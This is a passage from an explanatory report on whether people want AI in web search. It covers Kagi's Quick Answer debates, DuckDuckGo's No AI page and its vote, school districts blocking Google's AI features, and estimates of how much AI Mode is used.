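The main comparison has weaknesses too. Adult communities have different users and different reasons to visit, so their activity may not show what would have happened elsewhere on Reddit. If Google began ranking ordinary Reddit discussions higher for some other reason, comments there would also have risen. The United States, which has many Reddit users, had AI Overviews from May 2024, so the "before" period included three months of the feature. Comments also don't measure visits, since a community could gain commenters while losing many more people who only read.

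Websites that lose visitors can now opt out of Google's AI search features, but this may not help them much. Agarwal and Sen point out that the summary itself makes people less likely to visit any website. If a recipe site opts out, Google can still summarize other recipes and show that summary above the site's link. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that Google could instead show only a line or two of the summary, or ask people whether they want one. The experiment didn't test either design, so their effects on clicks and satisfaction are unknown.

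## What do users say they want, and what do they choose?

Neither complaints nor usage reliably shows how many people like or dislike AI in search. People who dislike it post complaints, sign petitions and switch search engines, while people who like it mostly just use it. Usage figures can also include people who don't want AI summaries, because Google shows its summaries to everyone.

Kagi's users pay for search, argue about it on a public forum, and can search without AI.

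### Kagi tries automatic answers

Many of the angriest posts on Kagi's forum are about AI answers that users didn't ask for. Users later recalled that when Kagi introduced automatic quick answers, any query beginning with a question word could trigger one, for existing subscribers as well as new ones. One subscriber complained that AI text scrolled out and got in the way just as they moved the cursor towards a link. They had been planning to buy a family plan for their parents but were now thinking of leaving.

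In person, however, Kagi's founder, Vladimir Prelovac, found that most users he spoke to had never noticed the Quick Answer link, including some very technical ones, and that they were impressed when they saw it work. The people who would benefit most would probably not find the feature unless Kagi turned it on for them, but others wanted all language model features off by default. Kagi decided to roll back some of the automation until it had a better design.

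Prelovac still defended the idea, comparing an AI answer to the boxes that show the weather or a share price above the links. Kagi had just closed 40 reports of faulty results from its clock, calculator and unit converter boxes, and Prelovac noticed that users seemed more forgiving of those. That may be reasonable, because a language model's mistakes are much harder to predict. A broken unit converter usually makes the same mistake every time, so Kagi can find the fault and fix it for everyone.

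In March 2024, Kagi announced the "q" shortcut for Quick Answer in *WolframAlpha partnership, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large in Assistant* (2024). The shortcut suits people who want control, but not those who have never heard of the feature. They are helped more by the question-mark trigger, which is on by default for new users.

This is why Kagi and some of its customers disagree about whether Quick Answer is opt-in. Prelovac says it is, because nothing runs until the user does something. The subscriber who started the thread *Make AI Quick Answer opt in by default* calls it opt-out, because new users have to find a setting to stop their question marks from triggering it. They predicted that newcomers from outside the technology industry would blame Kagi for the model's mistakes, and that somebody might act on a dangerous one. They proposed showing new users an ordinary results page with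 a button for Quick Answer and a clear warning that the answers can be wrong.

Another user wanted Kagi to bring the question words back. This user had long overlooked the Quick Answer button just below the search bar, and suspected that the original complaints came from an unusual group. Forum regulars care a lot about search, while people on a free trial are the most likely to miss the feature and the least likely to post about it. The suspicion is reasonable, especially since many subscribers came to Kagi to get away from Google's summaries. The forum is good evidence of what annoys people and why, but not of how many Kagi users feel the same.

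### Would people pay more for search without AI?

Some subscribers would rather have a cheaper plan without AI than an off switch. In an early thread, a user called theothertom asked for such a plan, saying that Kagi's summaries had been wrong every time and slower than reading the pages. The user also worried that AI would take developers away from the rest of the product. If Kagi couldn't offer the plan, theothertom wanted a way to disable the AI features, partly so that the company could count how many people valued them. Prelovac replied that the features cost nothing unless people used them, so a separate plan would only create extra work.

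Prelovac answered more fully in a later thread, *Provide a plan without AI functionality*, saying that a plan without AI couldn't be cheaper. A search costs Kagi about 1.5 cents, which Prelovac put at 100 to 1,000 times the cost of an exchange with an AI model, so people who ask a model instead of searching save the company money. Prelovac suggested that a "Pure Search" plan might make sense at $15 a month, against $10 for the existing plan, and likened it to paying extra for organic food.

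Prelovac's own figures imply a smaller gap. For the 1.5 cents a search costs, Kagi could buy about 4,500 words of output from Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. A 300-word reply would cost about a tenth of a cent, or roughly a fifteenth of the cost of a search. Kagi saves that money only if people skip the search. Quick Answer summarises search results, so Kagi pays for both the search and the model.

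At least one subscriber said they would pay more for a plan without AI. Prelovac asked whether they would still want it if a single button on the $10 plan hid every AI feature. The button would probably satisfy people who find AI distracting. It might not satisfy people who object to funding AI companies, though they can sound the same on a forum, because Kagi would still pay those companies when other subscribers used the features. Prelovac didn't know whether hundreds or hundreds of thousands of people wanted a plan without AI.

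Subscribers can hide the features with custom CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks, but this takes some skill, and *New setting to completely remove/hide Quick Answer* points out that it won't work for most people. It complains about an orange Quick Answer icon that floated over the results on a phone, covered some of the text and was easy to tap by mistake, so even an on-demand feature can be a nuisance.

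### Summary, chat or both?

Some users think AI summaries don't belong in search. In *Kagi vs Google Search?*, a Mac forum discussion, one person called quick answers "neither fish nor fowl". They used Kagi to find pages and an AI when they wanted an AI response. They had tried Kagi Assistant but thought Perplexity was far better.

This position is coherent. Someone who has already decided to look for pages gains nothing from a summary, and someone who wants an answer may prefer a tool that can also handle follow-up questions. That reverses the usual case for summaries, which is that they are the modest option because they leave the links in place. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, so most people who chat with an AI haven't given up ordinary search. The figure doesn't show whether they keep the two apart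 as deliberately as the Mac user does.

Others rely on summaries. The subscriber who started the thread *Quick Answer doesn't work since updating the Orion browser on iOS iPhone* used the feature for nearly every search and was upset to get "no answer at all", only a list of results, which is what the other subscribers had asked for.

Kagi has since made its summaries more like chat by adding three suggested follow-up questions to each answer and a way to continue the conversation in Kagi Assistant (*Quick Answer gets an upgrade*). One user liked having the answer but objected to the suggestions because they wanted to decide for themselves what to ask next. A subscriber who thinks Kagi should concentrate on search said the company's public statistics showed Assistant conversations falling for months while members and searches increased. People may have lost interest in the Assistant, or they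 may have been having fewer but longer conversations.

### Votes and surveys

DuckDuckGo held a public vote on AI in search from 16 to 26 January 2026. According to Feedbagel's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Triples After Google's AI-Focused I/O Announcements*, 175,354 people took part and 90% opposed AI.

People chose whether to take part, so even a large number of votes doesn't make the result representative. If DuckDuckGo's users were evenly divided but opponents were nine times as likely to vote, the result would still be 90% against. DuckDuckGo also advertises its AI-free search, so its vote was likely to attract people who want that. Still, more than 150,000 people cared enough to vote no, which is a substantial number for a small search engine.

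Surveys can avoid this problem by choosing who to ask, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 57% of people prefer traditional search for important topics. Someone with that preference could still want an AI summary when checking a film's release date. "Traditional search" is also ambiguous, because an ordinary Google search now often includes an AI Overview. A person who reads the summary and then opens a link might reasonably say they used traditional search.

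Taylor also says about 82% of people haven't used generative AI regularly, yet Google claims 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews. Both figures could be true, because Google counts people who see a summary, while survey respondents may think only of tools they open on purpose.

Someone who wouldn't turn summaries off also wouldn't necessarily miss them. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose summaries disappeared were just as satisfied with Google as everyone else, though many of them might have said beforehand that they found the summaries useful.

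### The rush to DuckDuckGo's No AI page

People who change search engines care enough to make an effort. DuckDuckGo runs a No AI version of its search, which turns off every AI feature and filters out as much AI-generated content as the company can manage. After Google announced its redesigned search box on 19 May 2026, DuckDuckGo reported a surge in visits to this page and in downloads of its app.

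The figures below vary with the dates they cover. The first, third and fourth rows come from Tom's Guide's *Google is force-feeding AI with no way to opt* and Gadget Review's *DuckDuckGo Installs Surge 30% as Users Reject Google’s AI Search*, and the second comes from MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026).

| Measure | Average increase | Peak |
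|---|---|---|
| Visits to the No AI page, first week | 22.7% | 27.7% on 24 May |
| Visits to the No AI page, 19–28 May | about 84% | More than triple on 28 May |
| US app installs, 20–25 May | 18.1% | 30.5% on 25 May |
| iPhone installs, same period | 33% | 69.9% on 25 May |

If the first two rows use the same baseline, most of the increase came in the last three days, when visits must have averaged more than three times the normal level. Visits were up only about 23% in the first week but averaged 84% above normal from 19 to 28 May. TechCrunch published DuckDuckGo's installation figures on 26 May, so some of the later visitors had probably read about the page in the news. DuckDuckGo was also promoting browser extensions that make No AI search the default, and one person who installs such an extension could add dozens of visits a week.

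DuckDuckGo supplied most of these numbers and benefits if people believe them. But according to Gadget Review, the outside analytics firm Apptopia also estimated that daily downloads had risen, by 29% in the United States and 12% worldwide, so the company didn't make up the increase. DuckDuckGo also said that growth was several times higher in the United States than elsewhere, which suggests that people were reacting to Google's announcement.

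Percentages can make a small movement of users look large. If one in every thousand AI Overviews users left Google for DuckDuckGo, DuckDuckGo would gain 2.5 million people, with little effect on Google. In *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results*, Bonggolto (2026) sees growing demand for control over search but no danger to Google's dominance.

Choosing DuckDuckGo doesn't always mean rejecting AI. The company offers its own AI summaries, called Search Assist, and a chatbot, and lets people turn both off. Someone who switches to it and leaves Search Assist on may have objected only to having no choice about using AI.

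### Working around the missing off switch

Google still doesn't let users turn AI Overviews off permanently, and the "Web" filter works for only one search at a time, so people who dislike the summaries look for other workarounds. A reader commenting on the MacRumors story had just discovered the trick of adding "-AI" to the end of a query. In a Google search, a minus sign excludes pages that contain the word after it, so this can also remove useful results, particularly in searches about AI.

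Browser extensions can hide the summaries automatically, but people have to find one and trust it with their search pages, and it may stop working when Google changes its design. Changing the default search engine is more reliable. On Apple devices, people can select DuckDuckGo as the default but not its No AI page, so they have to turn off the AI features in DuckDuckGo's settings.

Google's AI summaries sometimes direct users to a competitor. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that suggested DuckDuckGo's No AI page to someone who had searched for a phrase such as "no AI". The suggestion was embarrassing for Google, but it answered the question well.

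The workarounds take effort, so the people who use them must dislike the summaries quite strongly. Other users may also dislike them, since many people never change a default setting and some may find a summary mildly annoying but not worth installing software to avoid. A permanent off switch would give a better count of the people who don't want summaries, though it would still miss those who never open the settings. Google could learn more by asking a random group of users once whether they want summaries, then letting them change their minds later.

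### The dispute over search in schools

Schools have more power than individual users, because one decision can change search for hundreds of thousands of students. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) traces the current dispute to August, when Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom. Within weeks, New York and Los Angeles imposed their moratoriums, which cover elementary and middle school students in New York and all students on school devices in Los Angeles.

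In November, Google refused to offer schools search without AI. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called this a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*).

Gonez was speaking at a committee meeting on Friday 13 November, where members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a group that campaigns for limits on classroom technology, also spoke. By Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from student devices. The district described the suspension as temporary and said it wanted students' experiences to be "age-appropriate and safe". It had blocked AI Mode for students but not staff at the start of the school year. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, said Los Angeles could also "change the default search engine literally overnight".

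Google answers that it shares the schools' aim of helping students learn and doesn't want students to use AI as a shortcut. But the step-by-step lessons it promised weren't yet available in November, and schools that just wanted the old list of links would still not get it.

Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI features without losing search. They argued that Google's position, as reported in the press, made the company appear to be punishing schools that didn't use AI.

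The dispute is strong evidence that some large institutions want search without summaries, but weak evidence of what students want. Officials made the decision after pressure from organised parents, and a student with homework due may well prefer a quick answer. The schools also have a reason to object to accurate summaries. If an assignment is meant to give students practice in finding and comparing sources, a perfect summary defeats that purpose more thoroughly than a poor one. Adults looking up a shop's opening hours aren't trying to practise research, so a policy that suits schools may not suit everyone else.

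### Is AI Mode growing because people choose it?

Some users look for ways to avoid AI, but many others are using it more. Similarweb counted 126 million visits to AI Mode in June 2025 and 279 million in May 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026). Goodwin reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data by October.

Google's claim of more than a billion monthly users doesn't fit these visit counts, because each user must make at least one visit, so Google and Similarweb must be counting different things. Similarweb may cover fewer countries or devices, for example, or may leave out conversations that begin inside an AI Overview.

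The 6.8% also depends on both how many people use AI Mode and how many prompts each of them enters. The average number of prompts per session more than doubled between January and October. If Similarweb counts every prompt as a search, that alone would nearly double AI Mode's share, even if the number of users stayed the same. Longer sessions could mean that people find the conversation useful, or that the first answer wasn't good enough and they had to ask again.

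Most of the doubt is about how many people arrive through the follow-up box in AI Overviews. A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much this route could contribute. Suppose people make 100 ordinary searches, 43 of them bring up a summary, and one in every 12 summaries leads to an AI Mode session with two prompts:

43 ÷ 12 × 2 ≈ 7.2 prompts

7.2 ÷ (100 + 7.2) ≈ 6.7% of all searches

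That would account for almost all of AI Mode's share in October, even if nobody opened it from its tab. The real proportion could be higher or lower, but fairly few follow-up questions would be enough to produce that share.

Few people seem to have used AI Mode when they had to seek it out. Search Engine Journal describes a field experiment in which participants used it for 0.6% of their searches at the start. The researchers then sent 94.7% of one group's searches to AI Mode. Search sessions fell by about 0.92 a day, from an average of 4.0, and fell most among the heaviest Google users. Some people may have taken their questions elsewhere, while others may have settled in one conversation what used to take several searches. Sessions lengthened by only about 26 seconds on average. The researchers warned that people who chose AI Mode freely might behave differently.

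People may want a feature even if they were led to it. Someone who types a follow-up question is choosing to ask it, even if Google put the box where they were already looking. Many of these people would probably never have found a chat assistant behind a tab. Similarweb also found that Google queries have become longer, as people write for a system that answers them. This is one of the better signs of real demand, since typing a full question takes more effort than typing two keywords.

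Google could show whether people choose AI Mode or are just sent there by publishing how many AI Mode sessions begin in an AI Overview, how many people leave after one question, and how many later open AI Mode from its tab. If most people who arrive through an AI Overview never return on their own, AI Mode's growth mainly reflects where Google put the box, but if many do return, they discovered something they want through it.
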